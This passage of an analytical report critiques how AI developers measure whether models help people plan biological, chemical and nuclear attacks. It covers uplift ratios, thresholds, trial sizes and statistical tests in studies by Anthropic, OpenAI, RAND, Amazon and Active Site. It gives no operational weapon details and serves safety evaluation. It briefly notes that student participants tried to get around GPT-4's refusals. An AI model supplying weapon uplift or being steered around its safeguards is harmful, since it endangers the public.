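| Claude Mythos Preview | Not stated | Up to 0.68 | Not stated | 4.3 |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic said in advance that either a score more than twice the control group's or an average below 4.5 critical failures would be an important sign of increasing capability. The model met neither threshold, but it came very close to the first, with a score 1.97 times the control group's. That ratio implies a control score of about 0.34, so a rise of 0.01 in the assisted group's average would have brought the ratio to 2.

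Differences in the time allowed make it hard to compare the models. Anthropic rightly compared each assisted group with the control group from the same trial. The Opus 4 control group had only two days and scored about 0.27. Opus 4.5 would have shown an uplift ratio of about 2.4 against that group and crossed the threshold, partly because its users had two more days. The same problem affects the apparent decline from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, since participants using Opus 4.6 had one day less.

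The published figures for the same model also vary between system cards. The Opus 4.6 system card reports a score of 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures for Opus 4.5, whereas the earlier card reported 0.668 and 5.8. The later card does not explain the change.

In that card, Anthropic also replaced the failure threshold after consulting experts. It now required an average below 1.8 critical failures, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet when physically carrying out a protocol. The threshold of twice the control score no longer appears in the card. Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, too many to meet either the old or the new failure threshold, so the change did not affect its verdict.

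The change in threshold did matter for the next model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of its system card, reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures and that none produced a complete protocol. This result would have crossed the November 2025 threshold but fell well short of the February 2026 one. The summary also gives scores ranging from 0.27 for a control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview in an agentic set-up, where the model works through many steps by itself. The ratio of those two scores is 2.5, but 0.27 is also the control score from the old Opus 4 trial, so it may not be the right comparison.

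A simple calculation shows how much the two thresholds differ. If the 18 failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 per protocol would mean that about 0.6% of protocols had none, and an average of 1.8 would mean about 15%. Real failures probably cluster, because weaker participants make more of them, so the share of flawless protocols would be higher in both cases.

A good argument for the stricter threshold is that one critical failure would probably ruin the attempt, so an average of 4.5 is a long way from success. But Anthropic had described the earlier threshold as a sign of increasing capability, and it gave warning sooner. Keeping both would have been better, with 4.5 as a reason to investigate and 1.8 as the point where Anthropic could no longer rule the capability out. Publishing how many participants had no critical failures would also help, because an average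 of 5.8 could hide one protocol in ten that had none.

### Written plans and laboratory work

A written test takes days, costs relatively little, and can cover steps that no one could safely or ethically perform. It detects missing knowledge and poor planning well. But a plan written largely by the model will score well even if the participant who submits it could never carry it out. Anthropic acknowledges that success at writing protocols may correlate poorly with success in the laboratory.

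Written tests have generally shown more uplift than laboratory tests. In Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants with Claude Opus 4 wrote much better plans for acquiring a weapon than those with only the internet. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices with models from the first half of 2025 were more than three times as accurate on biology questions as novices without them. In Active Site's laboratory study, participants with models from about the same period finished the core tasks no more often than the control group. The people and tasks also differed between studies, so the change from paper to laboratory can't explain the whole gap.

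Tacit knowledge is one likely reason for the gap. It is practical know-how that is hard to put into words, such as recognising healthy cells by sight. Both of Active Site's groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone do the work helps more than reading instructions.

In Anthropic's first laboratory pilot, in 2024, eight people followed basic protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts think. However, the tasks were so easy that the model had little room to help, and eight people are too few to show much.

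The larger trial partly supports that idea. More than half of Active Site's control group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which was more than the team had expected. Fewer than a fifth assembled the DNA or produced the virus. Assembling DNA also depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials, which takes more knowledge than manual skill, and the models often got these choices wrong. Better models could therefore change that result even if novices' manual skill did not improve.

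Laboratory tests also leave out much of what an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which made success easier by removing some of the obstacles an attacker would face. But its participants had only 156 hours and could not study the tasks at home, which made success harder than in reality. Neither difference has an obvious effect on the uplift ratio.

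The two kinds of test are more useful together. The Los Alamos team recommends running large laboratory studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, then building quicker tests of those points for each new model. Evaluators could also have trained staff carry out a sample of written plans for harmless tasks. If higher-scoring plans didn't work more often, a doubled written score would be poor evidence that a model brings anyone closer to success.

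## Setting how large the uplift must be

After choosing an endpoint, an evaluator must decide how large a gain would matter and whether to state it as a ratio or a difference. The two measures can rank the same results in opposite orders, as they did for the science graduates and doctoral students in the earlier invented example.

### From success rates to expected harm

Converting results into harm helps to settle which measure matters more. Expected harm without the model is the number of attempts, times the chance that an unassisted attempt succeeds, times the harm each success causes. If the model changes only the chance of success, the evaluator can subtract the harm without it from the harm with it:

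Added expected harm = attempts × (assisted success chance − unassisted success chance) × harm per success

The term in brackets is the absolute uplift. The table applies the formula to an invented threat with 50 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success.

| Success without the model | Success with it | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift (points) | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
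| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 | 10,000 |

Success triples in two rows, but tripling from 10% adds a hundred times as many deaths as tripling from 0.1%. One of the two most harmful results has the lowest ratio in the table.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product of attempts, success and harm to compare companies' thresholds, and multiplies it by a factor for how the developer releases the model. If identity checks cut attackers' effective access to a tenth of what a public release would give them, the developer could tolerate ten times the absolute uplift for the same added harm.

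An important advantage of the ratio is that it can stay the same between a test and the real world. Suppose a model raises the chance of writing a workable plan from 20% to 40%, and one in 100 people with a workable plan could carry out the rest. The chance of complete success then rises from 0.2% to 0.4%. The ratio is still 2, but the absolute uplift falls from 20 percentage points to 0.2. Before drawing any conclusions about harm, an evaluator who tests one stage and reports a difference therefore has to estimate how often people would complete all the other stages.

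Even the ratio doesn't carry over if people have several ways to complete a stage, as Anterola and colleagues think they do for some parts of a biological attack. If each of two independent routes works 30% of the time, someone who can try both succeeds 51% of the time. A model that doubles the success rate of one route raises the overall success rate to 72%, a ratio of 1.4.

An uplift ratio also describes harm only relative to the harm already expected. If the number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, a ratio of 2.8 adds 1.8 times that expected harm, and a ratio of 5 adds four times as much. Judging whether either increase is acceptable requires an estimate of the harm expected without the uplift.

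### Attempts that a trial cannot count

Researchers recruit the participants in a trial and ask them to attempt a task, so the trial doesn't measure whether the model would lead more people to attempt an attack. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack and 10 succeed. If a trial correctly finds that a model doubles the success rate, the expected number of successes rises to 20. But if the model also makes an attack look feasible to another 50 people, who succeed at the same doubled rate, there will be 30 successes and the expected harm will triple.

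The newcomers might be less committed or less able than those who would have tried anyway, and so add fewer than ten successes. A larger trial would not help evaluators estimate the difference, so they need intelligence reports, case histories or expert judgement.

### Anthropic's acquisition-planning trials

Anthropic has published numerical thresholds for uplift and trial results to compare with them. In the trials, participants drafted a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, because Anthropic regards the internet as the most easily accessible alternative to a model. The assisted group also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

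Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes two trials from early 2025, one with company employees and one with Sepal contractors. Participants had 12 hours over two days. In the round for the Claude 4 models, published in May 2025, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days.

| Participants | Model | Control score | Assisted score | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
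| Contractors | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 | 26 |
| Anthropic staff | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 | 30 |
| Contractors | Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 |
| Contractors | Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 |

Anthropic had registered a different rule before the first trials. An average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate that the model had capabilities requiring ASL-3 safeguards, and scores below 50% would suggest that people had got several key steps wrong. It then added two thresholds for the uplift ratio, based on what it called further threat analysis. A ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

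No participant in any of these trials wrote a plan free of critical failures. One Anthropic employee scored 91% with Claude, above the 80% that Anthropic wanted the group to average, but that plan would still have failed. The scores therefore can't be used as probabilities of success in the expected-harm formula. The share of plans that would have worked was zero in both groups in every trial, so the models' absolute uplift on that measure was also zero.

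Deloitte updated its rubric for the Claude 4 round. Under the new rubric, Anthropic's figure for the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by more than a quarter, from about 2.1 to 1.53. Both figures are below the lower threshold of 2.8, so the verdict on that model stayed the same. The thresholds did not change with the rubric, however. If Opus 4's ratio had been higher under the old rubric by the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5 instead of 2.53, well above the lower threshold.

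Ratios are so sensitive to marking partly because they depend on how many easy marks the rubric contains. Suppose ten of the 100 marks were for things everyone got right. Without those marks, the same plans would have averaged 53 out of 90 in the Opus 4 group and 15 in the control group. The ratio would have been 3.5, but the difference would still have been 38 marks.

### Lines that no result could cross

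A control average of 25% limits the ratio to 4, so the Claude 4 trial could not have reached the 5-fold threshold even if every assisted participant had written a perfect plan. Neither could the two earlier trials, where the highest possible ratios were 4.2 for the contractors and 3.7 for Anthropic's staff.

| Control group's average | Highest possible ratio | Assisted score needed for 2.8 | Assisted score needed for 5 |
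|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4 | 70% | Impossible |
| 30% | 3.3 | 84% | Impossible |
| 36% | 2.8 (just under) | Impossible | Impossible |

The 2.8-fold threshold was attainable in the Claude 4 trial, but the group using the model had to average 70% to reach it. If the control group had averaged 36%, no model could have exceeded the threshold, because 2.8 times 36% is more than 100%, and the trial would have cleared every model Anthropic tested. A developer could unintentionally get such a control group by recruiting slightly better-educated people or by letting them see the AI answers in search results.

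The Claude 4 card offers an alternative to the 5-fold threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, but doesn't define the term. If it means the assisted score minus the control score, this threshold was also impossible to reach, because the control group scored 25% and the largest possible difference was 0.75. The term may instead mean the assisted group's score, since Anthropic had registered an 80% average for the earlier trials and the caption of the card's results chart calls the groups' marks "raw scores". On that reading, a model could reach the threshold, which is 3.2 times the control score, and the group assisted by Opus 4 scored 17 points below it.

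Anthropic derived the two ratios for a "real-world" trial and then applied them to written plans. It called this conservative because real attackers would also need materials, persistence and practical skill. That reasoning is fair for the lower ratio, 2.8. If models help people more with writing than with laboratory work, as most of the evidence so far suggests, a written trial would reach that ratio sooner than a real-world one.

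Anthropic's upper threshold, a fivefold increase, can't be reached on a rubric where unaided people already get a quarter of the marks, because aided people would need 125% of them. A small pilot would have exposed this problem before Anthropic adopted the threshold. A fivefold increase is possible in a real-world trial, where perhaps one person in 100 would succeed unaided and five in 100 would have to succeed with AI.

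An evaluator can avoid the ceiling by reporting uplift as a share of the largest gain possible. Opus 4 raised the score by 38 of the 75 points above the control average, or about half, and Sonnet 4 by 17, or about a quarter. This share can always reach 100%, but the evaluator would still have to explain why a given share was dangerous.

### What the margins could mean

Neither card defines the figures after the ± signs. They could describe how much individual participants' scores varied or how uncertain the group's average is, and whether the trial was informative depends on which they are.

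The 13 points are very unlikely to be a standard error, a common measure of the uncertainty in an average. A standard error equals the standard deviation of individual scores divided by the square root of the number of people, so a standard error of 13 points for nine people would imply a standard deviation of 39 points. With a control average of 25%, that is close to the largest standard deviation possible. It would require a couple of people with no model to write nearly perfect plans and everyone else to score almost nothing.

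The table gives approximate ranges for the true ratio under three other readings. The first two rows are 95% confidence intervals, and the first assumes nine people in each group. The third row pairs the lowest assisted average with the highest control average, then the highest assisted average with the lowest control average.

| If the ± figure is | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation of individual scores | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
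| A 95% margin of error on each average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| A firm limit on each average | 1.3 to 6.3 | 0.8 to 4.4 |

Opus 4's measured uplift of 2.53 does not show that its true uplift was below 2.8, because the true value could be on either side under all three readings of the ±. For Sonnet 4, the trial gives decent evidence that the true uplift was below 2.8 if the ± is a standard deviation, but not under the other two readings. The system card does not specify which reading is correct.

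The margin for Opus 4 was narrow even before considering statistical uncertainty. If the control group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been exactly 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 percentage points lower would have been enough to lower the average that much.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Opus 4's result of 2.53 was below the lower threshold of 2.8, so the model passed on a literal reading. But Anthropic judged the result too close to the threshold to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, and released the model with them in May 2025. It released Sonnet 4 with the weaker ASL-2 safeguards.

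Anthropic said it had not determined that Opus 4 required the stronger protections, and that it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold. The decision to apply them followed from Anthropic's rule at the time, which called for stronger safeguards in cases of doubt, and it was the right decision given how small the trial was.

Other evidence pointed the same way. Opus 4 did two long virology tasks by itself. It scored 0.83 on one, above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for ruling the capability in, and 0.72 on the other, in the range that calls for more testing. Deloitte's experts questioned the model over three days and reported that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

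Anthropic had also largely made the decision already. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic decided after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. Opus 4 would probably have had these protections even if the measured ratio had been 1.9, so it would be wrong to cite the trial as a case where a ratio triggered safeguards.

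The evidence for keeping Sonnet 4 under the weaker safeguards was less clear than its ratio suggests. Its scores on the two virology tasks, 0.55 and 0.635, were both above the 0.50 threshold that Anthropic used to rule out the capability. The trial also used an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the final one. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the outcome.

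In February 2026, Anthropic's Risk Report still listed 2.8 as the ASL-3 line, but Anthropic had not repeated the trial for Claude Opus 4.6 and gave Opus 4's result instead. It now automatically applied ASL-3 safeguards to any model at least about as capable as Opus 4, and reserved the expensive trials for weaker models whose need for those safeguards was in doubt.

That saves money where the answer would make no difference. But a trial can now only lead Anthropic to relax safeguards, so the concern is a falsely reassuring result. Groups of 8 to 10 people and a ratio with a low maximum both make such a result more likely.

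### What is public about the threat analysis

To derive a ratio from expected harm, a developer needs the number of attempts, the unaided success rate, the harm per success and how much added harm it will accept. Anthropic's system cards for these trials give the two thresholds but none of these figures. They say that the company's best estimates of how test results translate into real uplift are based on a "probabilistic model", and that it remains unsure about that translation.

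Anthropic says it withholds the details of its threat models to avoid encouraging misuse. A footnote to its ASL-3 report lists some of the uncertainties, including the number of potential attackers, how long they would need access to a model, and the complexity of the process. It is reasonable for Anthropic to keep secret which weapons and steps it considers most likely. But publishing the number of expected deaths it would tolerate seems unlikely to help an attacker, and without that number outsiders can't tell whether 2.8 is strict or lax.

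The "acceptable" and "significant" thresholds are also fairly close together. If they share a starting point, the added harm at the "significant" threshold is only about 2.2 times that at the "acceptable" one. Published estimates of the underlying risk are uncertain by much more than a factor of 2.2.

### Published risk models

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published the kind of calculation that Anthropic keeps private. Righetti works at GovAI, a research organisation, and his report came out after Anthropic had begun using its lines, so it cannot be their source. He estimates the risk that an individual or very small group starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. His model multiplies six quantities:

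- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share who would get past practical obstacles, such as detection
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic
- the deaths that an epidemic would cause

He then states his two capability thresholds as trial results. In the first, access to AI enables an extra 10% of science and technology graduates to complete the laboratory work within three months. In the second, graduates using AI can write attack plans that a national security panel rates at 7 out of 9 on average. He estimates that if a model met both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from about 2,000 a year to 14,000.

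His figures for laboratory success show how ratios and differences diverge. The last column multiplies the number of people by the absolute uplift.

| Group | People | Before | After | Uplift ratio | Absolute uplift (points) | Extra people able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 | 30,000 |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 | 2 million |
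| Everyone else with the money | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 million |

The PhDs have the largest absolute uplift but by far the smallest effect on the number of capable people. As with the invented groups of attackers earlier, group size matters more than the gain per person. He also thinks the groups differ in how often their members would try.

Righetti also assumes that the model would lead more people to try. He doubles the yearly rate of attempts among graduates and the general population, to 0.06 and 0.02 per million, and leaves the rate for PhDs at 0.3. Multiplying his central estimates suggests that about half of the added risk comes from this assumption, which no uplift trial could test.

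Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the same scenario was 8,000 expected deaths a year, not far from his 14,000. But both 90% ranges are wide, with his running from 1,200 to 305,000 and theirs from 550 to 250,000. The similar medians are some reassurance that his figure is not an outlier, though the reviewers could see his estimates when they made their own, and nobody has data that could prove the whole group wrong.

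With his starting point of 2,000 deaths a year and no change in attempts, an uplift ratio of 2.8 across the whole process would add about 3,600 expected deaths a year, and a ratio of 5 would add 8,000. Anthropic may have used very different figures. If its figures were similar, it counted a few thousand expected deaths a year before safeguards as "acceptable", and people outside the company might want to debate that judgement.

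Righetti compares his result with the $100 billion in damage he takes from OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's definition concerns how bad an event would be, while his result is an average that includes many years in which nothing happens. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a similar mismatch when they compare annual expected losses with the $1 billion in California's law, which applies to a single incident. A developer that wants a limit on expected harm has to choose one directly, because neither definition provides one.

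When a trial has few successes, a threshold in percentage points can also lead to a different conclusion from one stated as a ratio. In the Active Site trial, the usual 95% interval for the difference on the three core tasks runs from about −9 to +6 points, which rules out a gain of ten points. The interval for the ratio reaches 2.62, so the same data can't rule out a large proportional increase. Active Site's participants and tasks differed slightly from those in Righetti's threshold, but the example shows why a developer should choose between percentage points and a ratio before seeing the results.

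Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common minimum threshold for all companies and concluded that they could not yet defend a number for biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare for anyone to observe how often people attempt them, how often the attempts succeed or how many people die. The team also found no biological test that covers the whole process, still leaves room for models to improve and has been validated across companies.

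Instead, they describe what a future threshold might look like. Experts would estimate the uplift at each stage, with ranges, and a computer would combine the estimates thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible ratios. The threshold would be met if the 90th percentile of that distribution exceeded a value fixed in advance, such as 2. With that value, a one-in-ten chance that the model more than doubles success would be enough. This rule is more cautious than comparing a single average with the same value, and it makes uncertainty part of the decision.

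They would also count only uplift at the practical stages that currently stop most attackers, and ignore gains in planning and general knowledge. Their own formula doesn't fully support this. When the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, doubling the chance at the planning stage doubles the chance of complete success, however hard the later stages are. The absolute gain would be tiny if attackers nearly always fail at those later stages. The restriction therefore suits a threshold in percentage points better than the ratio they propose.

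The borrowed 2-fold threshold comes from Anthropic's virus-protocol trials, not its acquisition-planning trials. Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 1.82 for virus protocols and 2.53 for acquisition planning, so a threshold set for one task can't be assumed to suit the other, even when the company and model are the same.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from Amazon, bases its reliability criterion on an absolute likelihood of success rather than a ratio or difference. Its definition of "reliably" gives no frequencies, but an appendix requires the estimated likelihood of success to reach 4% for biological weapons, 7% for radiological, 17% for nuclear and 55% for chemical. The model Amazon tested exceeded only the radiological threshold.

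A threshold set as a fixed likelihood stays reachable however well the control group does. But like any level of performance, it needs to be paired with a measure of uplift, which Amazon's other criteria supply. The spread from 4% to 55% illustrates how much a sensible threshold can vary with the threat. An evaluator who applied a single ratio from one trial, such as 2.8, to every weapon would be assuming that the tolerable increase in risk is the same proportion of the starting risk for each.

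## Deciding what the result shows

A trial may find "no significant difference" because the model doesn't help people or because the trial was too small to detect real help. In the Active Site laboratory trial, 4 of 77 people with models finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 with only the internet, for an uplift ratio of 0.79. The simplest formula gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 2.83. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* uses a method that is better suited to so few successes, and reports 0.24 to 2.62. Only the first interval would contain a threshold of 2.8, like Anthropic's for acquisition plans.

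If 6.6% of people succeed without the model, a trial needs about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the usual 0.05 significance level, and about 100 in each group to detect a tripling. Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 in each group. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns against treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect without considering the trial's power and precision.

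Judging safety by statistical significance also rewards developers for running small trials. In the earlier example of a model that doubles success from 10% to 20%, a trial with 100 people in each group misses the effect about half the time, and a trial with 20 in each group misses it more than 85% of the time. A developer that spends less on its trial is therefore more likely to report no significant uplift.

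### Testing whether a worrying effect is absent

In an ordinary test, the evaluator assumes that the model has no effect and checks whether the data contradict that. In an equivalence test, the evaluator instead assumes that the effect is large enough to worry about and checks whether the data contradict that. The strict form sets a limit on both sides, but a safety evaluator usually needs only the upper one. The evaluator picks the smallest uplift that would be worrying, calculates an interval for the measured uplift, and checks whether the whole interval lies below that value. The table shows four invented results for an evaluator who worries about a doubling.

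| Interval for the uplift ratio | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.4 | No significant difference | Rules out a doubling |
| 0.4 to 3.1 | No significant difference | Cannot rule out a doubling |
| 1.1 to 1.7 | Significant uplift | Rules out a doubling |
| 1.3 to 3.6 | Significant uplift | Cannot rule out a doubling |

A developer that reported only significance would call results with intervals of 0.7 to 1.4 and 0.4 to 3.1 "not significant", though only the narrower interval is reassuring. It would also raise an alarm over an interval of 1.1 to 1.7, where the model helps people but by less than the developer considers worrying.

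A one-sided test of this kind conventionally uses the upper end of a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out an effect exactly at the threshold. For Active Site, the upper end is about 2.3. The table applies the test to several thresholds. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least as low as Active Site's if the true ratio equaled the threshold. The last column assumes that the model has no effect and that 6.6% of people succeed.

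| Ratio to rule out | p-value for Active Site | People per group for an 80% chance of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 1,070 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 365 |
| 2.8 | 0.03 | 165 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 70 |

These figures are rough because there were only nine successes. The trial is fairly good evidence against a near-tripling, but it doesn't quite rule out a doubling. An evaluator with a threshold of 1.5 would have learned very little from it.

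Ruling out a doubling is much harder if the model helps a little. If the true ratio were 1.4, close to Active Site's pooled estimate for a typical task, a trial would need nearly 1,200 people in each group. No trial discussed so far is nearly that large, so a developer with a low threshold should expect inconclusive results and decide beforehand what to do with them.

Evaluators can also estimate the probability that the uplift exceeds the threshold. Active Site's Bayesian analysis put the ratio for the three core tasks at 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that the models helped at all. That interval implies a probability of about 7% that the models at least doubled completion. A 7% probability is easier to use in a decision than "p = 0.759", but it depends on the statistical model, and the team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

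### RAND and OpenAI in 2024

The first controlled studies of AI and biological attack planning used ordinary significance tests. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes one in which the research organisation RAND randomly assigned 15 small teams, playing attackers, to plan with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The models dated from summer 2023. RAND compared the average viability of the two groups' plans and found no significant difference (p = 0.64).

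Even if RAND had split the 15 teams almost evenly, a difference would have had to be about 1.6 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If the standard deviation of plan scores were 20 points, the models would have had to add about 32 points. RAND's result is good evidence against an enormous effect, but the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used the model.

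| Score | Gain for experts | Gain for students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The larger gain among experts doesn't show that GPT-4 helps experts more, because only they had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get around its refusals. The gain in completeness may also partly reflect style, since models write long answers and people working from websites don't record everything they find.

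None of these gains was statistically significant under OpenAI's rule. OpenAI ran a separate one-sided test for each measure, task and group of participants, and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, and correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 0.001. When comparing 25 people with 25 others, the smallest effect a test has an 80% chance of detecting would then rise from about 0.7 standard deviations to nearly 1.2.

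OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that outcome. Critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, objected that the correction for multiple comparisons was too strict for outcomes that overlap so much. OpenAI said that such corrections guard against false positives, but that a false negative in this field could do far more harm.

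The correction is meant to limit false positives, since 50 uncorrected tests of a useless model would produce two or three on average. But choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would raise the same suspicion as choosing any other convenient endpoint. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by naming total accuracy as the single primary endpoint before the study. The study is still reasonable evidence of a small gain, and OpenAI's summary, "at most a mild uplift", is fairer than "no significant uplift" would have been.

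An evaluator who wants to clear a model can use several equivalence tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, provided the model has to pass all of them. Each added test makes false reassurance less likely, because a model with a dangerous effect on any endpoint can be cleared only if that endpoint's test misses the effect.

To judge whether the gains mattered in practice, OpenAI also treated an accuracy score of 8 as a level of concern, although in principle only a 10 meant that the step would work. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but the differences were again not significant. OpenAI concluded that nobody yet knew how large an increase in access to information would be dangerous.

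RAND had concluded that language models did not increase access to such information at the time. Its results don't really conflict with OpenAI's, since RAND's study could easily have missed a gain as small as the one OpenAI measured. OpenAI suggested that the two conclusions might differ because its own study used a larger sample, a model that didn't refuse requests, different scoring, shorter sessions and individuals instead of teams.

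OpenAI had another reason to keep its sample small. Every participant learns something about biological threats, so a larger or repeated study gives more people that knowledge. The usual advice to recruit more participants therefore carries a safety risk that it wouldn't in a trial of office software.

### Amazon's joint rule

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports a study with 527 participants and a much more elaborate decision rule. Amazon tested a pre-release model on plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, with three groups for each type of weapon.

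| Group | First day | Second day | People, all weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Internet only | Revised the plan with the model | 178 |
| Control only | Internet only | – | 178 |
| Model only | Wrote a plan with the model | – | 175 |

(The group sizes add up to 531, not 527, a discrepancy too small to affect the verdicts.)

Amazon measured uplift on new plans by comparing the model-only group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. It measured uplift on revised plans by comparing each crossover participant's second plan with their first. Four to six experts scored each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. They rated the accuracy and completeness of each stage on 11-point scales and estimated the chances that each stage and the whole attack would succeed.

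A model provided "material uplift" if at least one of these scores met every part of a joint rule:

- The gain was significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction.
- The gain was at least 10% of the scale, which means one point on an 11-point scale or ten percentage points on an estimated chance.
- Both of these held for new plans and for revised ones.

Requiring a minimum gain prevents a large study from finding material uplift when the gain is trivial. OpenAI's 0.88 would have fallen just short of this minimum, since 10% of a scale from 1 to 10 is 0.9. But Amazon applied the minimum to the measured gain, which varies by chance around the true gain. If the model truly improved a score by exactly 10% of the scale, the measured gain would reach the minimum only about half the time. The gains for new and revised plans would both reach it about a quarter of the time if the two results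 were independent. The number of scores partly compensates, because any one of them can lead to a finding of material uplift. Even so, a finding of "no material uplift" under this rule doesn't mean that Amazon ruled out a 10% gain.

Amazon would conclude that uplift had occurred overall only if the model also met all its other criteria. At least 10% of the model's output had to reach the level of an expert teacher. At least 70% of plans had to include scientific instruction from the model, which Amazon detected by looking for words such as "steps" together with words such as "gram". The plans also had to be likely enough to succeed, judged against how often past plots had succeeded.

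### The four verdicts

Amazon learned very little from the keyword test, because 96% to 98% of plans passed it for each weapon. The table gives the other results, with the threshold for each estimated chance of success in brackets. For nuclear weapons, delivery means acquiring material and smuggling it abroad.

| Weapon | Material uplift | Expert-level output | Chance of delivery | Chance of mass casualties |
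|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

A note under the paper's results table gives the threshold for the chances of success as 70%, which no weapon would have passed. The thresholds shown here come from the appendix and match the paper's pass and fail marks, so the 70% in the note was probably copied from the keyword test by mistake.

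The radiological verdict is harder to confirm, because the paper's written account doesn't show whether the result met the joint rule. That rule requires a gain in both new and revised plans, but the written results mention a significant radiological gain only in new ones. The recommendations also include only the question of why the model helped people create radiological plans, not revise them. Technical experts gave new plans written with the model an average 28% chance of delivery, and revised plans 17%. These figures don't show whether revision improved the plans, but they don't suggest that the model helped equally in both cases. Amazon also reports that new and revised plans changed significantly in opposite directions for at least one weapon, which it doesn't name.

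Other defensible rules would have changed several verdicts.

| Rule | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rule, as Amazon reports it | No | No | Yes | No |
| Any clear gain in new or revised plans | Probably | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Expert-level output in 10% of cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert-level output in 50% of cases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
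| Chance of mass casualties, lower of two panels | Yes | No | Yes | – |
| Chance of mass casualties, average of two panels | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

The chemical conclusion is the least secure. The model improved the operational side of revised chemical plans by an amount that Amazon says approached its threshold, but the joint rule discounts gains limited to revision. An attacker who already has a rough plan might benefit from such a gain.

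Amazon's conclusion about mass casualties from biological weapons depends on how it combined the estimates of two expert panels. The technical panel put the chance at 2.6%, and the operational panel, made up of terrorism and security specialists, put it at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, which fell below the 4% threshold. The average of the two, about 11%, would have exceeded it.

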